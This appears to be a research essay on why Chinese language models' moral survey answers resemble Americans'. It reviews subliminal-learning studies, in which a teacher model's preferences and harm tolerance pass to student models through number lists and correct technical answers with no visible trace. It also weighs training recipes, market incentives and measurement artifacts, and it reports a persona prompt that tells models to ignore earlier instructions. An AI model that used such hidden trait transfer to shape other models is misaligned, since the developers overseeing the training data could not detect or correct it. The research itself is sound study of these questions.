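The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues in September 2026 supported the original finding but showed that it depends on the trait and the model. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06 percent of answers after training on ordinary number lists, and in about 78 percent after training on lists from a teacher model told to love Trump. Qwen also became less likely to refuse the question.

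Naming Trump is closer to expressing a value than naming a favourite animal is, though a model can do so without adopting any of his policies. Other results were weaker. Some students named their teacher's animal less often than the control student did, and Mistral's 8-billion-parameter Ministral model picked up almost none of its teacher's preferences. Training on chess moves also passed on preferences, but less strongly than training on numbers. In every case the student was a copy of the teacher's base model, so the study did not test transfer from an American model to a Chinese one.

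In the October study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did test different models. They used small models whose starting weights, training data and architecture they could vary separately. Most of the detailed tests used a version of Pythia, an open research model, with only 160 million parameters. The researchers counted how many student models named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did.

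| What the teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither starting weights nor order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 points |
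| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, more students beat the controls than chance would explain, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights. But sharing them makes a large difference. A typical successful transfer between different Pythia models was less than a fortieth the size of the same-model one, though a few were much larger, up to 61 points. The strongest of these transfers tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general ability to write, which no company would accept.

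Some of the signal in these small models came from how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with randomly ordered ones in which each number was as common as before. The new lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the same-model effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in the larger OLMo models. Any student can learn which numbers are common, whatever its starting weights, but that doesn't explain why it would connect them with the same animal.

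Transfer between different models worked better when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and shared starting weights gave no consistent advantage. But the probabilities include one for the word "bear" itself, so the preference is partly visible in what the student learns from. Removing animal names from the comparison almost eliminated transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger Pythia. A Chinese company that buys Claude's replies gets finished text, so these stronger results probably don't apply to it.

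More data doesn't seem to close the gap between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training students on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats, a hundred times as many lists as in the September reproduction. After training, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

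Training data can carry a preference that a student model fails to learn. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would make a Qwen model most likely to write a given set of lists. The instruction they recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Their method also worked on some lists from which a student of the same base model had learned nothing, and a different way of training could make such a student pick up the preference. The weak transfer between model families might also become stronger with other training methods, although nobody has shown this for a Chinese student and an American teacher.

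All this evidence is about simple traits and mostly about small models. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues call favourite animals and trees simplistic and leave more complex traits to further research. An instruction to think about owls all the time also creates a much stronger preference than any company's assistant has about divorce. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests a more complex trait in a larger model. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters got better at counting letters by learning from the ordinary answers of a copy that had practised the skill. However, this was a skill rather than a moral view, and the student had the same starting weights as its teacher.

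### Can code and reasoning carry moral views?

Code and reasoning give a teacher model more ways to influence a student than number lists do, because they contain words. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites one earlier study in which hidden influence passed to a different model more easily through ordinary language than through numbers, and another in which hidden influence passed between model families through training on ordinary language.

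In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested something close to a moral view. They trained two copies of the model Qwen3-32B as teachers, using 22 short scenarios. One learned to accept a risk of harm to people for a practical goal, and the other learned to avoid it. Both teachers then answered thousands of science and mathematics questions, writing out their reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, so the data contained no harmful requests, refusals or wrong answers.

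Student models built on other base models were each trained on answers from one of the two teacher models. They were then tested on scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model chose to avoid the risk.

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teachers (Qwen3-32B) | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
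| Qwen2.5-7B students | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B students | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The students ended up almost as far apart as their teachers. IBM, an American company, makes Granite, so here a Chinese teacher passed a moral tendency to an American student through correct answers to science questions. A Chinese model trained on an American model's answers could similarly pick up that model's caution about harm.

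Part of the signal was in the roughly 2 percent of positions in the answers where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". When the students didn't learn from those positions, the difference shrank by about 60 percent for Granite and 30 percent for Qwen. Neither having another model rewrite the answers nor later preference training for safety removed the difference.

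The Granite students hardly differed, however, when their teachers were built on a Mistral model. Training also didn't consistently change the students' willingness to help with harmful requests, which is a different aspect of safety. A student may therefore learn to give more weight to people's safety in one kind of decision without picking up the rest of the teacher's moral outlook.

The experiment in which Liu, Xu and colleagues gave students nothing but answers to ordinary test questions is closer to the Chinese case, since it included an American teacher and a Chinese student, but the effect was far smaller. Depending on which Llama teacher's answers they learned from, the students differed in how often they sided with one group of Americans:

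| Model | Difference on questions that the teachers' training covered | Difference on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| The teachers (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 students, 3 billion | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| OLMo 2 students, 1 billion | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen 3 students, 1.7 billion | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |

Qwen's difference was about a fortieth of its teachers' on the covered questions, and some of it may not reflect values. When the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order, the teachers' apparent leanings usually reversed too, so the teachers had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers. On one of the three sets of test questions, two teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they chose option 1. The students also learned from answers with letters and from worked mathematics, so a preference for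 certain numbers can't explain everything. But they might still have picked up a general habit of choosing early or late options.

Several things could explain why Tang and Yen found so much more. Their teachers wrote out their reasoning for every question, whereas on two of Liu, Xu and colleagues' three tasks the student saw only a number or a letter. Tang and Yen's teachers were also larger and answered correctly, whereas the Llama teachers were poor at mathematics, and Qwen's mathematics score fell from 69 to 30 percent after it learned from them. A model's willingness to accept harm may also affect how it reasons about ordinary problems more than its views on American politics do. We can't tell which of these differences matters without an experiment that varies them one at a time.

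Tang and Yen's result is more relevant to what Chinese companies reportedly collected, since reasoning and code normally come with explanations. It also concerns a trait that matters in the surveys, because a model that puts people's safety ahead of a practical goal might well rate statements about care highly, as the models in Haslett and colleagues' study did. Views on divorce, casual sex and homosexuality are harder to explain this way. They have little to do with solving equations, and no experiment discussed here has tested whether technical answers can pass them on.

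Real technical data is also less neutral than a list of numbers. Someone might ask Claude for a program that secretly copies a spouse's messages to another phone, and Claude would probably object that this invades the spouse's privacy. A student model trained on that reply would learn an opinion about marriage, even though a developer could label the exchange "programming". The opinion is stated openly in the text, so this kind of transfer needs neither shared weights nor a hidden signal.

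Hidden transfer would be weaker in real training than in the experiments for two reasons. In the experiments, all of a student's new data comes from one teacher, while a company mixes answers from Claude, GPT, its own models and people. Researchers also deliberately gave the experiments' teachers opposite traits. If Claude and the model that would otherwise have written the answers have similar views on divorce, using Claude makes little difference to the student's views, even if Claude's pass on perfectly.

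### An experiment with a Chinese student and an American teacher

Researchers could settle much of this with models that anyone can download. They would take an American model such as Gemma and train one copy to consider divorce acceptable and another to disapprove of it. Both copies would solve the same programming and mathematics problems, explaining their work in full. The researchers would keep only problems that both copies solved correctly and that had nothing to do with family life. They would then train separate copies of a Qwen base model on each set of answers.

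They would then ask every student model about divorce in Chinese and in English, both as a survey rating and as a request for advice, with the answer options in different orders. If the tolerant teacher's students were more tolerant of divorce in every version of the question, training on technical answers would have passed a moral view from an American model to a Chinese one. Comparing the students' answers with those of human survey respondents would show whether the change also brought them closer to Americans' answers.

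The number of students matters because results vary between repetitions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ points, when identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, researchers need about this many students per teacher:

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 3 points, detecting an effect as small as the 1.5 points in Liu, Xu and colleagues' Qwen students would take about 63 students per teacher. A handful would be enough to detect an effect as large as Tang and Yen's. A small study that found no effect could therefore rule out a strong effect but not a weak one.

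A second pair of student groups would learn from the same technical answers plus 500 replies to people with marriage problems, written by the same two teachers. This would compare hidden and open transfer directly. If the students differed only after training on the 500 replies, we could learn little about where a Chinese model got its views on divorce by counting technical exchanges with Claude.

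## Could something other than shared data explain the similarity?

Something other than shared data probably explains part of the similarity. Developers in both countries train assistants to avoid harm, which could raise a model's ratings for care without any American text. Surveys can also make models look more alike than they are. But neither explains well why Chinese models side with Americans on casual sex and homosexuality. There is less evidence that Chinese companies chose Western values to suit foreign customers, or that greater capability alone makes models agree more.

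### Training for harmlessness

Many developers train assistants to be "helpful, honest and harmless". Haslett and colleagues point out that, in moral foundations theory, harm is the opposite of care. Rewarding a model for showing concern for people's safety and feelings is likely to make it agree that caring for those who suffer is a virtue. Since Americans also put care first and Chinese respondents don't, this training could make a model look American even if Americans wrote none of its training data.

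This explanation fits the MFQ-2 result well, because care accounted for about a third of the gap. It fits the World Values Survey less well. Hitting a child is plainly a harm, so a harmless model should disapprove of corporal punishment. But a rule against harm doesn't settle whether divorce is acceptable, because some people think divorce damages children and others think staying in an unhappy marriage damages wives.

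The rule depends on a definition of harm, and Haslett and colleagues suspect that this definition comes from liberal assumptions. For example, a company might treat any answer that could insult gay users as harmful, and its model would then tend to avoid calling homosexuality unjustifiable. That would explain the model's answer, but not where the company got its definition of harm.

A broad principle such as harmlessness is compatible with different specific values. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, used Claude models to label the values that Claude expressed in 308,210 real conversations. Many of the 3,307 values it found fit under helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, such as "child safety" under harmlessness. When giving relationship advice, Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries". Another assistant could be just as committed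 to avoiding harm but stress duty to one's parents instead.

Chinese developers use similar language. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a late stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI and other companies also signed a joint safety pledge in December 2024. But China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites that pledge as an example of outsiders imagining more agreement than there is. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", so a company can promise it while thinking mainly of political stability. To know whether a Chinese developer's idea of harm matches an American one, we would need to see the instructions it gives to the people or models that grade answers.

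Several researchers think post-training matters more than web text. Negru and colleagues, in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, argue that nobody could deliberately reshape the values in a web-sized collection of text, whereas instruction data is smaller and mostly secret. This is a good argument about deliberate changes, but web text can also carry values that nobody put there on purpose.

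In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models from five countries, including China and the United States, a German-language questionnaire about Swiss policies. All of them landed in a narrow centre-left region, and the developer's country made no detectable difference. Barmettler takes the agreement of Chinese and Western models in German as evidence that pretraining data isn't the cause. That doesn't follow, because Chinese and American developers may well train on the same German web pages. He has better evidence from earlier research, which found that base models began near the political centre and moved left after instruction tuning.

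The training recipe is also hard to separate from shared data. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) searched training datasets for explicitly cultural content and found less of it at each later stage, with the lowest share in reasoning data. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, consists of model answers that GPT-4 graded. A developer who uses UltraFeedback to make an assistant more helpful also trains the assistant on an American model's judgements, even if few of the examples mention a culture.

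Unlike the shared-data explanation, the recipe explanation predicts that stressing harmlessness should raise a model's ratings for care even if the company pretrained it on Chinese text and post-trained it on examples that Chinese people wrote. It also predicts much less effect on the model's view of casual sex.

### Did Chinese companies choose Western answers?

A Chinese company that sells abroad has a reason to make its model give answers that foreign users like. It may also compete in public rankings where users vote for the better of two answers. If most voters are English speakers, training to win their votes would favour their tastes, even if nobody at the company discussed moral values.

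There is little evidence for a deliberate choice. Haslett and colleagues mention the possibility in one line, cite no company that has said it made one, and consider standard training methods and available data more likely. The suggestion in some studies that Alibaba or DeepSeek had foreign users in mind is also a guess based on the models' answers.

Buyl and colleagues thought Baidu was aiming at the Chinese market, so it should have less reason to make its models sound American. Yet the MFQ-2 answers of its Ernie 4.5 were also closer to those of Americans. American customers also don't seem to demand American values, since the House committees found that they choose Chinese models for practical reasons such as cost.

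A company trying to please everyone could also have its model give Western answers in English and more traditional ones in Chinese. Haslett and colleagues found only a small shift of that kind. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models Schwartz's 40-item values questionnaire in both languages. The lowest correlation between a model's English and Chinese profiles was 0.954, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6, so all ten models had nearly the same priorities in both languages.

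It is more believable that companies tolerate the American answers than that they choose them. Changing how a model answers questions about divorce takes effort, could make it worse at something else, and brings no obvious reward. But tolerance explains only why the answers stayed, not how they got there. A deliberate choice would show up as a difference between products. If a company's export model gave American answers and its domestic model, built on the same base, gave Chinese ones, their shared data couldn't explain the difference.

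### Do more capable models come to agree?

Models might also become more alike as they improve, whatever their origin. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models repeatedly chose which of two outcomes they preferred. The researchers then gave each outcome $x$ a utility with an average $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and picked the values that best predicted the choices:

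$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability. If parrots score 1.0 and kayaks 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 73 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues compared these utilities across models and found that pairs of models that did better on a general knowledge test had more similar preferences.

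Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining text causes the similarity, so this explanation isn't fully separate from shared data. A more capable model may learn the content of that text more accurately.

Part of the trend could also come from weak models answering erratically. Let a model's reliability be the share of the variation in its scores that would remain if researchers tested it again. Random error then shrinks the correlation between models A and B:

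$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Suppose the preferences of any two models have a true correlation of 0.9. Two weak models with a reliability of 0.4 will show a correlation of 0.36, while two strong ones with a reliability of 0.95 will show 0.86. Models would then seem to converge as they got stronger, even though their underlying preferences were equally close at every level. Mazeika and colleagues pooled repeated answers, which removes some of this measurement error, but they also found that weaker models gave contradictory answers far more often.

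In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. When the tasks were questions from Quora, the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79. All 20 models preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgements. On professional tasks the correlations were lower, around 0.5 to 0.6, and models tended to agree more with others of similar capability.

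The capability explanation predicts that last pattern. But most of the strong models are also newer, so their developers probably trained them on more recent web pages and with newer methods. Wang and colleagues had no base models to test, and they suggest that weak and strong models may have had different kinds of training. A preference for explaining concepts is also quite different from a view on abortion.

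Later studies raise doubts about how much we can learn from these preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied statements step by step and compared each version with 30 fixed statements. It found that models were less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had claimed, and that whether a model reasoned before answering mattered more than its size. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models, six of them Chinese. A single ranking predicted about 94 percent of each model's remaining choices on average, but Wang and colleagues report that offering models what they preferred did not reliably improve their work.

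A model's choices also depend on the kind of text it is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad priorities stayed the same, but the rate at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A model that treated one life in one region as worth two in another might treat it as worth five in a different kind of text. The developer's country didn't predict which way a model leaned. On subjective questions such as which country has "better vibes", the Chinese and French models and one of the American models all favoured poorer countries of the Global South.

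The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of leading models. It can't settle whether something other than shared data explains the similarity, because DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only Chinese model it includes. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built it, report clear differences in whom the models favour and trust, so capable models have not converged on everything.

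If capability were the main cause, newer models should also keep moving towards the same point. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models. The newer model had shifted in one political direction in six pairs and in the other direction in the other six, though a comparison this small could easily miss a slight trend. On *The Economist*'s map, DeepSeek's newer V4 Flash is much further from GPT-4o than the older R1 is.

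Greater capability also doesn't explain why the models would agree on American values in particular. A model that gets better at math, for example, doesn't obviously become more accepting of casual sex. Supporting this explanation would require evidence of two groups of models that shared no training text but still grew more alike as they became more capable.

### Can a survey make different models look alike?

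Many faults in a survey make models look *less* alike, because random error scatters their answers. Only some faults can create a false similarity.

Models can appear to agree because they all give the highest answer a survey scale allows. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from the values surveys. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Phi-3 gave the maximum of 10 every time they were asked whether homosexuality is justifiable. These models may still hold different views that the scale can't distinguish.

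Refusals can hide disagreement. If five of ten Chinese models accept homosexuality and the other five would call it unjustifiable but refuse to answer, a survey that drops refusals will find only acceptance. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the prompt. The refusals in Haslett and colleagues' study could have hidden disagreement in the same way.

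Filling in missing answers can be just as misleading. Barmettler recorded each missing answer as the midpoint of the scale, which gives any two models that refuse the same question the same score on it. But he excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, and he found the same clustering with other replacement values, so the shared scores can't explain much of his result.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals may change what it measures. Luther and Brown asked about "the average person", but models can give the same answer about what people are like and different answers about what is right. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because one model kept refusing the survey's question about how important God is. When they restored the original wording, the answers became more consistent and the refusals reappeared.

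Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how much of the difference between models is noise. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between wordings, then divided by the spread of the models' average answers:

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}} + \sigma_{\text{wordings}}}{\sigma_{\text{between models}}}$$

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent, so we should not read much into one model's exact position on a map. But the ratio also rises when the models agree, so a high ratio is not a good reason to doubt that models resemble Americans. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.5 points in total, the models' averages differ by 0.4, and Chinese and American people differ by 3. The ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.4, or 1.25, but the survey results could still easily show which nation the model is closer to.

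Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including three versions of Qwen and another Chinese model, Yi, was in the self-expression half of the map. They doubt that training data explains this, partly because AceGPT, which had extra training in Arabic, didn't move towards Arab countries. But AceGPT is weak evidence against English web text as the explanation. They couldn't place it on the map because it refused the question on national pride, and its developers had started from Meta's Llama 2, whose pretraining text was mostly English.

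### When models advise, vote and play games

If questionnaires created the similarity, it should be weaker when models do a different task. Huang, Qin and colleagues tested this with 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice, including one from a separated mother whose son was about to meet his father's new partner. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote possible actions, each meant to express one of Schwartz's ten values. Five Chinese and five American models then chose among four actions at a time.

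The models were still similar when they gave advice. Every pair had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 in how often they chose each value. But the models' choices matched their own questionnaire answers poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32, even though Chinese and American models were alike on the questionnaire too.

The test itself may explain much of that near-perfect agreement. The average of 47 American participants also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. If the actions expressing benevolence were mostly sensible and those expressing power mostly unpleasant, almost any group would rank the values similarly on average. The study had no Chinese participants, so we can't tell whether their average would have matched as well.

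Individual people disagreed far more than the models did, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, but each person answered only about 107 questions. Someone inclined to pick a certain value a quarter of the times it appeared could easily have picked it 12 or 38 percent of the time by chance. Most of the models answered 15,000 questions in five wordings, so chance hardly affected their profiles. A fairer comparison would give each model about 107 questions.

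Other tests found more variety. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared six American models on 30 everyday tasks. At least some of the models differed from each other on 27 tasks, and all six differed from one another on seven. Wang and colleagues asked their models to write about anything they liked, and 84 percent of the essays had a contemplative tone. But when the same models got free time with a computer, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns, for example, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

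Barmettler also had models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using the government's official summaries. On the questionnaire, the models had agreed most with left-wing parties. In the referendums, most agreed more with centre and centre-right parties, and a model's questionnaire position didn't predict its votes, though only eight models had usable results. The models also differed more in the referendums, but the differences didn't separate Chinese models from American ones. In German, xAI's Grok voted yes on 6 percent of the proposals and France's Mistral on 17 percent, while DeepSeek and Qwen voted yes on about half, much like GPT-5.4 and Claude.

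Chinese and Western models may differ slightly in games where players can cooperate or exploit each other. *Not a Monolith* (2026) tested Chinese developers' models with several prompts. Cooperative strategies came out ahead in six of 12 combinations of developer and prompt, compared with nine of 12 in an earlier test of Western models. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.21), and the study does not conclude that Chinese models cooperate less.

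Models differ in how well their ratings predict their behaviour. *STONIC* (2026) found that the values a model endorsed predicted its later choices between conflicting values in ten of 35 model configurations. Seven others failed at least one check, and 18 didn't give enough usable data. Surveys of Chinese models would be more convincing if researchers first checked whether each model's ratings predict its choices.

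Measurement faults can therefore explain some of the closeness between models, but they less easily explain the lean towards Americans, because a fault would have to push answers in the American direction on many questions. The maximum scores for homosexuality could push answers that way, but they wouldn't explain why models disapprove of corporal punishment.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

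Researchers can't separate these explanations by comparing finished models, which differ in too many ways. They would need to train new models that differ in one respect at a time.

Researchers could pretrain small models on web pages from before ChatGPT's release, so that hardly any of the text came from chatbots. Half of the models would learn mostly from English pages and half mostly from Chinese ones, with the same amount of text about family life. They would then post-train copies of each model on answers to the same questions, from either an American or a Chinese teacher model. The rest of the training would be identical.

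The new experiment could partly follow Liu, Xu and colleagues, who controlled the opinions in post-training and tested students of different teachers. But they started from existing base models, so they could not control the pretraining text, and they did not measure those models' opinions before post-training. The new experiment should test the base models too, using Christian and colleagues' method.

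After post-training, the researchers would measure how much closer each model was to American respondents than to Chinese ones. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Pretraining text | American teacher | Chinese teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly English | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Mostly Chinese | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Switching the pretraining language from English to Chinese reduces the American lean by 0.14 with either teacher model. Switching from an American teacher to a Chinese one reduces it by 0.06 in either language. Explanations other than shared data would have to account for the lean of 0.10 that remains with Chinese text and a Chinese teacher.

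The remaining 0.10 could still partly reflect American influence, because the Chinese teacher may have learned from Claude or GPT. A third group of models should therefore be trained on answers written by Chinese people. A fourth could be trained on the same answers, minus the examples that stress harmlessness. If the fourth group's ratings for care fell but its views on casual sex stayed the same, that would support the shared-recipe explanation. All the models should also give advice and make choices in both languages, with refusals reported separately, to show how much of the lean depends on the survey.

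Persona prompts might help show when a model acquired a political lean. Liu, Xu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer of the group they usually disagreed with. Models trained to side with Democrats from the start switched answers on 14 percent of questions, while those that started neutral and learned to side with Democrats later switched on 39 percent. Both the early and late training took place in post-training, but if pretraining works the same way, a Chinese persona should have less effect on a lean that came from web text than on one that came from an American model's outputs.

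Testing the capability explanation requires models of several sizes. If models trained on English and models trained on Chinese became more alike as they got larger, even with separate training text and separate teacher models, shared data could not fully explain the similarity.
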